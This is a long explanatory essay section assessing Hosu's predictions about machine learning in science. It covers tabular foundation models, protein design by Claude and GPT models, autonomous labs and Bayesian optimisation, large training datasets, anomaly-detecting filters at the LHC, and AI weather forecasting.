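Trees work well on tables because real tables are messy. House prices may jump at the boundary between two school districts, and a tree can split the data exactly there, while a neural network tends to smooth out the jump. Trees also cope well with columns that don't help with the prediction. For about twenty years, they were the leading method for this kind of data.

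*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, published by Noah Hollmann and colleagues in January 2025, describes TabPFN, a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables. It learned a general procedure for filling in a missing column. Given a new table with some of that column's values, it predicts the rest without further training. On classification problems with up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning.

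Later that year, Nick Erickson and colleagues compared many methods in *TabArena*, a benchmark of 51 carefully chosen datasets. Boosted trees were still strong, but other neural networks had caught up with them when given plenty of tuning time and when several models were combined. Pretrained models such as TabPFN were best on the smaller datasets, which matters to researchers because many scientific tables have only a few hundred or a few thousand rows.

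Hosu's defence that trees were only an illustration is fair here too, because TabPFN is as specialised as a tree. It handles tables and can't write text. But its design came from work on language, so the reader who objected that such methods were spreading to "inhuman" problems was right even about Hosu's favourite case.

### Language models that design proteins

Proteins are a harder test of Hosu's judgement because general language models now work on them directly. One common task is to design a binder, a small protein that sticks to a chosen target, such as a molecule on the surface of a cell. Many drugs work by binding to a target. Designing a binder is an "inhuman" problem in Hosu's sense.

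*How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that Claude models designed binders against 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22% and 35% of the designs bound. *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?* (Wilke, 2026) gives the total as 354 out of 1,320, or 27%. Adaptyv, a company that also runs competitions for human protein designers, tested the designs in its laboratory and found that Claude compared very well with past entrants.

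Claude did this with the same specialised software that human designers use. *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (Horsman, 2026) lists seven such programs, including RFdiffusion3, which generates protein shapes, and ProteinMPNN, which finds amino acid sequences that should fold into a given shape. Claude decided what to run and when. It also had a prompt of about 30,000 tokens (roughly 20,000 words) explaining how to organise a design project, which scores to trust and what tends to go wrong. The computing took 12,500 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about five days on a hundred chips.

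Wilke asked why Claude did better than the experts if everyone has the same tools. Two days later, Wilke offered an answer in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*. Claude's designs had gone through ESMFold2, a new specialised model that predicts how proteins fold and is unusually good at judging binders. Claude was prompted to use it, while few people outside a small circle knew how good it was. Wilke relies on the account of Brandon Frenz, an experienced protein designer. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because nobody has given human designers ESMFold2 and the same 15 targets to see whether they do as well.

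Horsman agrees that the specialised models did the hard part, but he sees value in what Claude added. Someone who has never designed a protein can now ask for one in ordinary language. That could speed up research as much as a better folding model would, because biologists with a target in mind far outnumber experts who can run seven programs in the right order.

OpenAI gave its model more of the design work. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from 24 November, describes models that design proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code. GPT-6.2 worked out the shapes of binders for five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) bound their targets. The paper that introduced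 the original RFdiffusion reported 19%.

The two rates come from different experiments, so the gap is only a rough guide. The average also combines targets with very different results. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) shows that 18 of the 35 successes were against one target, an immune signalling protein called IL-17A, while another target had just one.

The models succeeded far more often when they started from antibodies that already bound their targets. In a second experiment, they rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (about 70%) bound to their target. They also redesigned pieces of five antibodies used as drugs, and 179 of 272 versions (about 66%) still bound. Keeping an existing fit while changing the sequence is much easier than finding a fit from nothing, so these rates aren't directly comparable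 to the 11%.

A stronger, unreleased OpenAI model beat RFdiffusion, a specialised model, on one test of designing a protein around a fixed structural feature. The OpenAI model succeeded in 43.7% of attempts and RFdiffusion in 27.8%, while 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. A computer judged these designs, and no laboratory has made them. OpenAI also warns, according to oaoage, that the models may have memorised parts of some benchmarks.

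General-purpose models have learned a surprising amount about proteins from their training. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) describes an experiment by Tu and Chen in which Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 guessed the next amino acid in proteins from little-studied families. They guessed correctly much more often in real sequences than in shuffled ones, and did about as well as models built for the purpose. The paper also describes a benchmark in which thirteen general-purpose models ranked variants of a protein using only the sequences and a description of the experiment. Over 276 tasks, the best of them did better than most specialised predictors that also work from sequences alone, but worse than the leading specialised predictor.

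Hosu's view of which problems are valuable has held up well. People find it hard to read mammograms and design binders, so better software for these tasks is useful. But he was wrong to expect language models to contribute little to such problems. In 2026, the best results in protein design came from combining a language model, which did the planning, with specialised predictors, which did most of the calculation. Language models are taking on more of the work, so specialised tools may not always do the calculating.

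OpenAI's models are still weak at predicting a protein's full structure from its sequence, so a specialised model had to choose the candidates. Binding is only an early step towards a drug. Researchers still have to find out whether a protein binds to anything else, stays stable, has the intended effect in living tissue, and is safe.

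## Letting models choose which data to gather

Each of those tests costs time and money, so it matters which ones a laboratory runs next. In *If Van der Waals was a neural network*, Hosu complained that fitted models can only use the data people give them, and he blamed a circular problem. Nobody builds models that can identify which data they need, because no scientist wants to collect data for a machine, and scientists won't follow a model's instructions because no model gives good ones. The closest approach he found was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. But while a program can play millions of computer games for very little money, nobody will run millions of particle-collider experiments for it.

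He was too pessimistic about the models, because statisticians and engineers had already spent decades on methods for choosing the next experiment from the results so far. He was right that collecting the data was a problem, but robots have since eased it by doing much of the collecting.

### How a model picks an experiment

The usual method is Bayesian optimisation. Suppose a chemist wants the highest yield from a reaction (the share of the starting material that becomes product) and can change the temperature, the time and the amount of catalyst. The loop has four steps:

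1. The chemist runs a few experiments, often chosen at random, and fits a surrogate model to the results. This is a cheap stand-in for the experiment, which predicts the yield under untried conditions and how far off each prediction might be.
2. A scoring rule rates the untried conditions.
3. The chemist or a robot runs the experiment with the best score.
4. The program adds the result to the data, refits the surrogate model and starts again from step 2.

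Even simple models such as decision trees can estimate the uncertainty. A program fits a few hundred trees, each to a different random sample of the results, and the prediction is uncertain where the trees' predictions differ. Another common surrogate, the Gaussian process, assumes that similar conditions give similar yields, so its uncertainty is small near past experiments and grows with distance from them.

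In the table, the best yield so far is 70%, and the uncertainty is one standard deviation of a bell curve. In the last column, any result below 70% counts as a gain of zero.

| Candidate | Predicted yield | Uncertainty | Sum | Chance of beating 70% | Average gain over 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 2 | 72 | 50% | 0.8 |
| B | 66 | 8 | 74 | 31% | 1.6 |
| C | 50 | 10 | 60 | 2% | 0.1 |

The chemist would run A if the prediction were all that mattered, since it will almost certainly yield about 70% again. Choosing by uncertainty alone would lead to C, where the model has most to learn but a good yield is very unlikely. B has the highest sum of the two, because it is probably a little worse than A but could be much better.

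The program's choice depends on how much weight it gives uncertainty. If it multiplies the uncertainty by less than two-thirds before adding it to the predicted yield, it picks A. It picks C only if the multiplier is above eight, and B in between. Two other sensible rules also disagree. Picking the condition most likely to beat 70% favours A, while picking the one with the largest average gain favours B. If the chemist runs B and gets 58%, the refitted model will predict lower yields for similar conditions, and A may well come next. If B gives 78%, the program will look next at conditions close to B's.

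### How many experiments the loop saves

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed 63 benchmarks from 42 studies of such loops in chemistry and materials science. Their main measure is the acceleration factor, which divides the number of experiments a comparison method needs to reach a target by the number the loop needs. The median was 6, with a range of 1.3 to 100.

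Studies usually compared model-chosen experiments with randomly chosen ones, whose progress is easy to calculate. If 1% of all possible conditions are good enough, the chance that n random experiments all miss them is 0.99^n, which falls to one half at n = 69. An acceleration factor of 6 would cut those 69 experiments to about 12.

But chemists don't choose experiments at random. Adesiji and colleagues describe a contest in which 50 expert chemists and an optimiser tried to improve a reaction with ten adjustable features, using results from an existing set of experiments. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments. By the fifteenth, the optimiser's average had overtaken theirs, and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. On a much simpler problem, with only a temperature to set, the optimiser needed ten tries and people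 needed 13 or 14.

Models' advantage over random choice also tends to grow with the number of adjustable conditions. It is greatest after about 10 to 20 experiments per condition and then shrinks, because random choice eventually finds something good too.

The ten-year project described earlier has four years of thinking and six years of experiments done one after another. Cutting the experiments sixfold would shorten it to five years, while the saving over people on the temperature problem would shorten it only to about 8.4. Both figures assume that every experiment is part of a search for the best settings, but much research has some other purpose. Published results may also overstate the savings, since a team whose loop saved nothing has less reason to publish.

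### The A-Lab's disputed materials

In autonomous laboratories, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues (2023), in *The Future of Fundamental Science Led by Generative Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, knew of only a few early systems that had gone all the way from a hypothesis to an experiment and back.

The best-known attempt of that year was the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, described in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023). The team built it because computers were predicting new materials much faster than chemists could make them. Its robots mix powders, bake them in furnaces and scan the product with X-rays. Software compares the X-ray pattern with the expected one and uses the result to plan the next attempt. According to Chemistry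 World, the team reported that the A-Lab made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it tried to make.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) disputed this. The predicted compounds were ordered, meaning each kind of atom had its own fixed places in the crystal. In a disordered compound, different kinds of atom share the same places at random. The ordered and disordered versions of a compound can have very similar X-ray patterns. Leeman and colleagues concluded that two-thirds of the successes were probably known disordered compounds. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, conceded that a person could analyse the X-ray data better than the software had.

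The A-Lab team eventually went through the patterns by hand. In their *Author Correction*, they stand by 36 of the compounds, call four inconclusive and drop one that had been in the training data by mistake. They also explain that "new" meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily to science. Reviewers checked the new analysis, so there is good reason to think the robots made most of their target compounds. But the widely noticed claim that the lab had made dozens of new materials in under three weeks no longer holds.

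Ceder's team says the laboratory, which is still running, now does experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher (Sisson, 2026, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*). When a rack jams or a sample spills at night, a graduate student gets a message, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem remotely. People also still decide what to investigate.

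### Language models in charge of the loop

A language-model agent can propose an ingredient that people hadn't listed, while a surrogate model can only rank the options people give it. Two projects with OpenAI's models show that this ability to propose new ingredients is useful.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (February 2026) describes an experiment with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Cell-free synthesis makes a protein from its DNA using the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues asked GPT-5 for the cheapest way to make a fluorescent green protein. GPT-5 designed plates of 384 tiny wells, each with four copies of 78 recipes. A program rejected designs that the robots couldn't carry out. The robots mixed the rest, left them to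 react and measured how brightly they glowed. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round.

After six rounds and about 36,000 recipes, the cost had fallen to $422 per gram of protein, 40% below the $698 of the best earlier recipe. The new recipe also produced 27% more protein per litre. GPT-5 suggested more than 20 extra ingredients, and several ended up in the best recipes. Only two of the 480 plates it designed in the main rounds had serious errors. In one, a mistake in converting units left the wells with no added ingredients except two sugars.

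It is less clear how much of the saving came from GPT-5. The bacterial soup and the DNA make up over 90% of the cost of the earlier recipe, and the standard protocol used less of both in every reaction. If the yield per litre had stayed the same, using less would by itself have cut the cost to about $560, accounting for half the saving. People also improved the soup and the DNA halfway through, at the same time as GPT-5 got internet access and a paper describing the earlier record. Smith and colleagues compare their result with that record, so it remains unknown how well an ordinary surrogate model would have done with 36,000 tries.

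The length of each round bears on whether a runaway is possible. Each reaction normally took 20 hours, but even the last three rounds, which were faster than the first three, took about three weeks each. With a reaction this quick, rounds could get much shorter before biology set the limit.

The other project gave the model more freedom. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes how GPT-5.4, working with the company Molecule.one, looked for ways to improve several important kinds of reaction. The model generated and ranked thousands of proposals, and chemists picked four of the highest-ranked for testing. One, which surprised the chemists, was to add a mild oxidant called TEMPO to a reaction that forms the carbon-nitrogen bonds many drugs need.

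Molecule.one's robots ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds. The average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions yielding above 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. Chemists then repeated 14 of the reactions by hand at a larger scale, and 11 improved. Of the other three proposals, two worked in the robotic laboratory and one failed. The project took three months. OpenAI calls it "near-autonomous" because people wrote the prompts, chose the proposals, ruled out an unsuitable solvent and prepared the materials.

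Both projects relied on brute force as well as good suggestions. A smaller study, *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026), tested only how well an agent could choose which archived samples to measure next to find the best reaction in a set. The agent found it at about the seventh measurement, while a random order took 14.5 on average, which implies a set of 28. The agent therefore roughly halved the number of measurements. This is a smaller reduction than the median in the review of surrogate models, but a short list leaves less room for improvement.

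Other groups are trying to automate more of the reasoning. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) describes Eve, a robot originally built for drug research, which now uses language models to find open questions about yeast, propose experiments and revise its knowledge based on the results. But Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, judges that the full loop is "still often anecdotal" in biomedicine. Tests there are slow and expensive, and their results are often only partly informative.

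Hosu feared that scientists would refuse to become data collectors for a machine. At Ginkgo, people mostly prepared the chemicals and loaded and unloaded the robots. Outsiders may soon be able to use such laboratories. UCLA's *Abigail Doyle and collaborators awarded $19.5 million* announces an autonomous chemistry laboratory that will take proposals from other institutions, including two-year colleges.

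### Data made in bulk for training

A loop gathers data for one question at a time. Some companies and institutes are instead paying for enormous datasets, mainly to train models that can answer many questions.

Tahoe-100M is the largest published record of how cells respond to drugs. Vevo Therapeutics, a company now called Tahoe, made the dataset and released it with the nonprofit Arc Institute (*Tahoe Open Sources Tahoe-100M, the World's Largest Single-Cell Dataset*). The company put about 50 kinds of cancer cell together in each well, added a drug, and measured which genes were active in each cell. It then used the cells' DNA to tell the kinds apart. The dataset covers 100 million cells and about 380 drugs, each at three doses. Researchers hope to use it to build "virtual cells", models that predict how a cell will respond to a drug nobody has tried on it.

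BioSpace's *Vevo Therapeutics to Open Source Milestone Tahoe-100M Dataset* counts 60,000 experiments, from 1,200 drug treatments on 50 kinds of cell. Huang (2026), in *Cell lines that share a well are not independent observations*, shows why that number is too high. All the cells in a well share the same culture, dose and handling, so any accident affects them together. Huang's cleanest test compared two untreated wells on each plate, which should have been the same. Where one kind of cell differed between the two wells, the other kinds differed in much the same way, with a typical correlation of 0.70. The dataset fills 14 plates of 96 wells, so it contains at most 1,344 independent treatments.

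This makes it hard to tell how much the models have improved. Developers often test a model on one kind of cell after giving it data from other kinds in the same well, so it can get a high score by learning quirks specific to that well. Huang retrained versions of two published models and gave them data from a second well with the same drug instead. Their scores fell by about a quarter to a third. The data are clearly useful, since the models kept most of their scores, but some of the apparent progress came from how developers tested them.

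Funders are still paying for larger collections. UCSF's *Tahoe Therapeutics Raises $30M to Build World's Largest Dataset* (2025) reports that the money will go towards a dataset of a billion cells. Arc Institute has also announced a project with Tahoe and the research organisation Biohub, each contributing millions of dollars, to measure more than 120 million cells under 225,000 combinations of treatment and cell. Given Huang's results, the number of separate wells matters more than the number of cells.

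In chemistry, researchers can calculate training data without a laboratory. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 140 million calculations of a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. Meta produced the dataset, which covers 83 elements and systems of up to 350 atoms. The calculations took billions of processor-core hours, and each billion would cost $10 million at an assumed price of one cent an hour. A model fitted to the results can predict a new molecule's energy in a tiny fraction of the time it takes to calculate it.

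*UMA* (2025) describes models that Meta trained on an early release of 75 million of these calculations, together with data on other materials. Meta reports that a single UMA model does about as well as, or better than, models specialised in one area. *Zatom-2* (2026) also uses samples from the dataset, along with samples from a similar collection for solid materials.

Researchers also fill gaps they notice in the data. Models of molecular crystals, which include many drugs in solid form, had mostly learned from isolated molecules. *Open Molecular Crystals 2025 (OMC25) Dataset and Models* (2025) supplies 27 million crystal structures to correct this. Hosu asked for something close to this, but here people worked out what the models were missing. The structures are snapshots from calculations on about 230,000 crystals, or nearly 120 per crystal, so here too the data is less varied than the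 total suggests.

Computed data are an exception to the argument that missing data will hold AI back, because a company with enough chips can generate as much as it wants. But the calculations rely on an approximate theory of how electrons behave, so a model that learns from them perfectly will also learn their errors, which only measurements of real molecules can correct.

### Where the loop goes wrong

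Robotic experiments can give noisy results. In the first plates at Ginkgo, results from copies of the same recipe often varied by more than 40% of their average. GPT-5 identified this problem in its notes, and Ginkgo's staff diluted some ingredients and replaced others that were clogging up the process, which reduced the typical variation to 17%. Averaging four copies halves the variation, so the early results were still uncertain by about 20%. If a laboratory tested a thousand equally good recipes with 20% uncertainty, the best would look about 65% better than average by luck alone. Basing the next round of experiments on that result would mean focusing on a recipe that was no better than the others. Smith and colleagues guarded against this by retesting some of their best recipes in larger containers. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, noise greatly increased the number of experiments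 needed on the most complicated problems.

A more basic difficulty is choosing a goal that a robot can measure. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025) points out that the standard method needs a fixed procedure and a measurable target, so researchers often have to simplify a real experiment to fit it. At Ginkgo, the robots screened recipes in tiny wells, but the final comparison with the earlier record used tubes, which let in more oxygen. The recipe that proved cheapest in the tubes had made only 0.29 grams of protein per litre in the wells, while another that did equally well in the tubes had made 0.72, so screening in the wells could easily have discarded the cheapest one.

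The team also chose the protein as a stand-in, partly because it glows. When they tried one of the best recipes on twelve other proteins, only six showed up clearly in a standard test, although a more sensitive test detected nine.

Sometimes the program optimises the wrong thing. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* introduces agents that design molecules and test them with laboratory robots. In a search for molecules that stick to the muscle protein myoglobin, the system seemed to have found a better one, 张 reports. Adding a control to the experiment showed that the molecule wasn't recognising myoglobin at all. The system then changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Without the control, a faster loop would only have produced more useless molecules like the first.

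Even a successful search can leave data that are hard to reuse. An optimiser runs most of its experiments near the conditions that look best and few elsewhere. Someone who later wants to know when the reaction fails, or how to make it safer, may find almost nothing relevant in thousands of results.

The results can also mislead people about causes. In the last round at Ginkgo, recipes with an ingredient called spermidine typically made 0.253 grams of protein per litre, and recipes without it made 0.131. Spermidine may not have caused this near-doubling, because GPT-5 decided which recipes got it and may have added it mainly to recipes that were already good. Smith and colleagues describe GPT-5's explanations, including the one about spermidine, as plausible but in need of further experiments.

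A laboratory can avoid much of this by choosing some experiments at random. For eight of the 78 recipes on each plate, a coin toss could decide whether to add spermidine. The difference in average results between the recipes with and without it would then be a fair estimate of its effect, and the search would lose only about a tenth of its capacity. Recipes chosen at random from the whole range would also give later researchers some idea of what happens far from the optimum.

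## Storing data for machines to learn from

It bothered Hosu that scientists forget their data once they have an equation, because later researchers can reuse only what somebody kept. *If Van der Waals was a neural network* describes two ways to record the same experiment, in which a beam knocks particles out of one material and into another. In the long version, the researchers write down which power source they used, what they pointed it at and for how long, and keep the microscope images of every sample. In the short version, they write that a certain number of electrons with a certain energy hit the material, and that its crystal lattice changed from one named type to another. Hosu thought the short version was probably better for a physicist, but that the long one might suit a program.

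### What a summary destroys

Suppose physicists recognise 16 types of lattice. A single byte can then record any change from one type to another, because there are only 256 combinations. A black-and-white image of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels takes up about four million bytes. Much of that is noise, but some of it may show tiny distortions or missing atoms that the lattice types don't describe. If those flaws determine which samples crack a year later, a model trained on the images could learn to predict the cracks, while a model trained only on the one-byte records would have to make the same prediction for every sample with the same record.

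Storing the images, and not only the names of their types, lets researchers sort them into 16 types, or into 20 if physicists change their minds about lattices. Researchers can't reconstruct the images from the names alone.

Summaries are better when data are scarce. A model given four million pixels can easily find a pattern that fits thirty samples by chance, which is much less likely with a single byte. A good category also reflects what physicists learned from thousands of earlier experiments. So Hosu's advice helps mainly when there are many samples, or when the model has already learned from similar images elsewhere.

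A lung ultrasound scanner sends sound into the chest and records the echoes as a rapidly varying signal. It normally turns the signal into a picture of how strong the echoes are, and a doctor judges by eye how much air the lung contains. Anandkumar (2026), in *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?*, reports that a model working on the original signal estimates the air much more accurately. This comparison replaces both the picture with the signal and the doctor with a model, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the raw data.

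Data can go missing at six points between an experiment and a model. In Hosu's example, they might look like this:

1. Selection: the operator photographs five spots on each sample and ignores the rest.
2. Compression: the laboratory saves the images in a format that smooths away faint detail.
3. Format: only the microscope maker's software can open the files, and it stops working on new computers.
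4. Metadata: the beam's settings are in a notebook, which stays in a drawer.
5. Indexing: the files have names like "scan_final_2", and nobody can tell which sample they show.
6. Access: the student who knew the password leaves, or a contract forbids sharing.

Data discarded during selection or lost to careless compression can't be recovered, and data in a lost notebook usually can't be either. Archivists can sometimes undo the other failures with patient work. Hosu complains that researchers often didn't record how they ran an experiment, because the details were too complex for a human-made model to use.

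### From 40 million crossings a second to disk

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a ring near Geneva, have to throw away nearly all of the enormous amount of data their experiments produce. Bunches of protons travelling in opposite directions can cross every 25 nanoseconds, or 40 million times a second. Some of the slots for bunches are empty, so the average is about 30 million crossings a second, according to *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in the CMS high-level trigger* (2026). CMS, one of the collider's large detectors, produces about 5 megabytes of data at each crossing. The table combines these figures with the rates in *Design and FPGA Implementation of WOMBAT* (2025).

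| Stage | Crossings per second | Data per second at 5 megabytes each |
|---|---|---|
| Available slots | 40,000,000 | 200 terabytes |
| Slots with protons in them | 30,000,000 | 150 terabytes |
| After the hardware filter | 110,000 | 550 gigabytes |
| After the software filter | 1,750 | 9 gigabytes |

About one crossing in 17,000 reaches the ordinary data stream. CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, says the LHC experiments together produce about 90 petabytes of data a year. The experiments' whole archive recently reached an exabyte, or 1,000 petabytes, half of it collected since 2022 (heise's *Milestone at the Large Hadron Collider*). If CMS kept everything, it alone would pass the yearly figure in ten minutes and the size of the whole archive in less than two hours.

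The hardware filter makes each decision within about four microseconds, using only coarse readings from part of the detector. Software then examines the data it keeps in more detail. Both stages mostly look for signs that physicists chose in advance, such as a high-energy muon (a heavy relative of the electron).

Such a filter can miss a new particle completely. The usual muon filter is designed for tracks that fall within a single crossing. A heavy charged particle moving at 30% of the speed of light covers only 2.25 metres before the next crossing. The layers of the muon detector span about 3 metres, so the particle's track is usually split across two or more crossings. In simulations reported in *Search for heavy long-lived charged particles with level-1 trigger scouting data* (CMS Collaboration, 2026), the filter caught none of these particles moving slower than about half the speed of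 light.

The collaboration looked for them in another kind of record, a summary of crossings that CMS has been saving since 2024, before any filter acts. The summary is about 10,000 times smaller than the usual record. The physicists still had room to store only one turn of the beam in 15, but within that turn they had every crossing and could join up the pieces of a slow track. They used the summaries to set limits on how often such particles could appear. For this question, a crude summary of every crossing in a turn was more useful than a full record of what the filters had selected, which complicates Hosu's preference for raw data.

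CMS makes the same trade-off in its software stage. Simsek (2026) describes two extra data streams in *Probing new physics with dedicated data streams at CMS*. "Scouting" keeps only the particles that the software has identified, which shrinks each event up to a hundredfold and lets CMS record around 10,000 events a second. It suits searches for something common but unremarkable, where the number of events matters most. "Parking" keeps the full raw data and delays processing until computers are free, so physicists can analyse the events differently later.

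### Filters that look for anything unusual

A filter fitted to data doesn't need a list of signs to look for. CMS runs two of these in its hardware stage, AXOL1TL and CICADA, and both rely on a type of neural network called an autoencoder. It squeezes the description of a collision into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the description from them. Physicists fit it to crossings picked at random, nearly all of which are ordinary, so it gets good at rebuilding ordinary collisions and stays bad at strange ones. The size of its mistakes then measures how strange a collision is. Since 2025, AXOL1TL has used the score

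anomaly score = Σ(x_i − x_i′)²

where x_i is one of the numbers describing the collision and x_i′ is the network's attempt to rebuild it, as *Proceedings of "Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation" LHCP26, 20/05/2026* (2026) explains. If the network gets five numbers wrong by 1 each, the score is 5. If it gets one of the five wrong by 10 instead, the score is 104, and the filter may keep the collision.

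The network has to fit on a chip that keeps up with every crossing, so CICADA's designers first train a large autoencoder, then train a much smaller network to predict the autoencoder's score directly from the energy deposits in the detector.

The two filters kept more than four billion events in 2024 (Vami, *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, 2026). Events that no other filter selected took up less than 1% of the hardware stage's output, so the experiment gave up very little to get them. Well-known particles such as the Z boson stand out clearly in the events AXOL1TL selected, although the program had been given no information about them. ATLAS, the LHC's other general-purpose detector, introduced its first filter of this kind for its 2026 data (*Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)*, 2026).

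Nobody has found a new particle this way. The best evidence that it could work is a test on stored data, in which a related method rediscovered the top quark without labelled examples. Physicists could work out the quark's mass and how it decays from what made the events unusual. CMS has applied five such methods to its 2016–2018 data and found nothing significant. All five were more sensitive than a general search but less sensitive than one designed for a specific particle. They are still useful because they could detect particles that nobody has thought to look for.

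These filters are an example of the new kind of data gathering Hosu predicted, since a fitted model now helps decide which measurements are recorded. They still depend on the data the hardware sends them. A filter that scores each crossing separately would miss the slow particles, just as the muon filter does.

### One archive for the world's weather

Weather forecasters have come closest to following Hosu's advice. Their agencies kept decades of readings from stations, balloons, ships, aircraft and satellites. But the readings are patchy, with dense networks in Europe and North America and hardly any stations in the Andes. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses them to produce ERA5, an archive of hourly estimates of the whole atmosphere on a single grid, with points about 31 kilometres apart.

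ECMWF fills in the grid by data assimilation, which combines readings with a forecast from a physics model. Suppose the model predicts 10 °C somewhere, with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer there reads 13 °C, with a typical error of 1 degree. The usual way to combine them is to weight each by one over the square of its error:

estimate = (10/2² + 13/1²) / (1/2² + 1/1²) = 12.4 °C

The real system does this for a vast number of values at once, and uses each reading to correct the estimates for nearby places. Where there are no readings, the archive contains roughly what the physics model predicted. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) note in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* that ERA5 uses a 2016 version of the physics model. Applying one version to the whole period prevents software upgrades from looking like changes in the weather.

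A neural network can learn from this archive by taking the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart and predicting the state six hours after the second. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own prediction as input for the next step, and sixty steps make a 15-day forecast.

Anandkumar's team trained FourCastNet, an early model of this kind, on only about 50,000 samples. Language models train on far more examples, but each FourCastNet sample covers the whole planet. In the version of the data that Alet and colleagues used, each snapshot has about a million grid points with 84 values at each, or about 87 million numbers.

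Google DeepMind's hurricane model, WeatherNext Cyclones, shows how well this can work. Alet and colleagues compared its general weather forecasts for 2023 with those of ECMWF's main physics-based system. The model's forecasts were better on 99.2% of the measures they checked, had errors about 11% smaller on average, and stayed equally accurate for about 26 hours longer.

The model forecasts hurricanes three days ahead as well as earlier models did two days ahead, which Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) equates with about a decade of normal progress. A 15-day forecast takes roughly a minute on one AI chip, so DeepMind can run 1,000 versions for each storm, which helps forecasters notice unlikely but dangerous outcomes. In 2025, the model helped the US National Hurricane Center warn Jamaica early about Hurricane Melissa.

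By September 2026, DeepMind's model had predicted storms' paths that season better than any other publicly available model or the Hurricane Center's official forecasts (Lowry, 2026, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*). The official forecasts are hard to beat because forecasters can look at the model's predictions before making their own.

### What the weather archive leaves out

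A hurricane's strength is harder to predict than its path. The fastest winds blow in a narrow ring around the eye, and a grid with points 28 or 31 kilometres apart averages them with slower winds nearby. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that AI models persistently underestimate how strong storms are.

To deal with this, DeepMind added a second source, a table of nearly 5,000 past storms with their positions, peak winds and sizes. When Alet and colleagues had the model predict the table's entries directly, its forecasts of storm strength improved immediately, because the table contained information that the grid had averaged away. The table is nonetheless a human summary of the sort Hosu distrusts, compiled by specialists at weather agencies from all the evidence they had.

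Models trained on ERA5 still rely partly on physical equations, because ECMWF used the laws of physics to fill gaps in the data. Anandkumar regards these AI weather models as "already physics-informed" and thinks this is why they generalise well. But some of them fail on weather more extreme than anything in their training data, much as the carbon dioxide network failed at a tenth of a litre.

*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) lists three drawbacks of relying on this kind of archive. A model trained on it inherits its errors, which are largest for rain and surface temperature. The version that forecasters use for current weather is always 6 to 12 hours old. The archive also leaves out much of the detail in satellite images.

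WeatherNext 3, DeepMind's newest model, takes in satellite images directly and learns to predict what individual weather stations will measure. This cut temperature errors in short-range forecasts by up to 30% compared with DeepMind's previous model and up to 40% compared with ECMWF's physics-based system. Rasp and colleagues measured these errors at stations they had kept out of the training data. Using fresh satellite images also let them issue a new forecast every hour, which gives two to three more hours' warning of rain.

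But with station readings alone, the model made large errors in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. Rasp and colleagues fixed this by adding 2,000 "pseudo-stations" for each hour, filled with values from the archive. So even the model that gained most from raw readings needed the physics-based reconstruction where readings were missing.

Two other projects didn't use the archive at all. Microsoft's ObsCast forecasts temperature, wind, humidity and rain up to 18 hours ahead for the mainland United States and Europe, where there are many weather stations. Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models*, found that ObsCast beat the leading physics-based forecasts for most conditions near the ground. It did worst along the Canadian border, because weather blows in from an area the model doesn't cover.

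OCELOT, a prototype from the US weather agency NOAA, tries to do the same for the whole world. It predicts up to 12 hours ahead and is still less accurate than NOAA's physics model (Gholoubi, McLaren and colleagues, 2026, *OCELOT*). The comparison with ObsCast suggests that a model can learn to predict the weather from raw readings if it has enough of them, and that equations help most where readings are too few.

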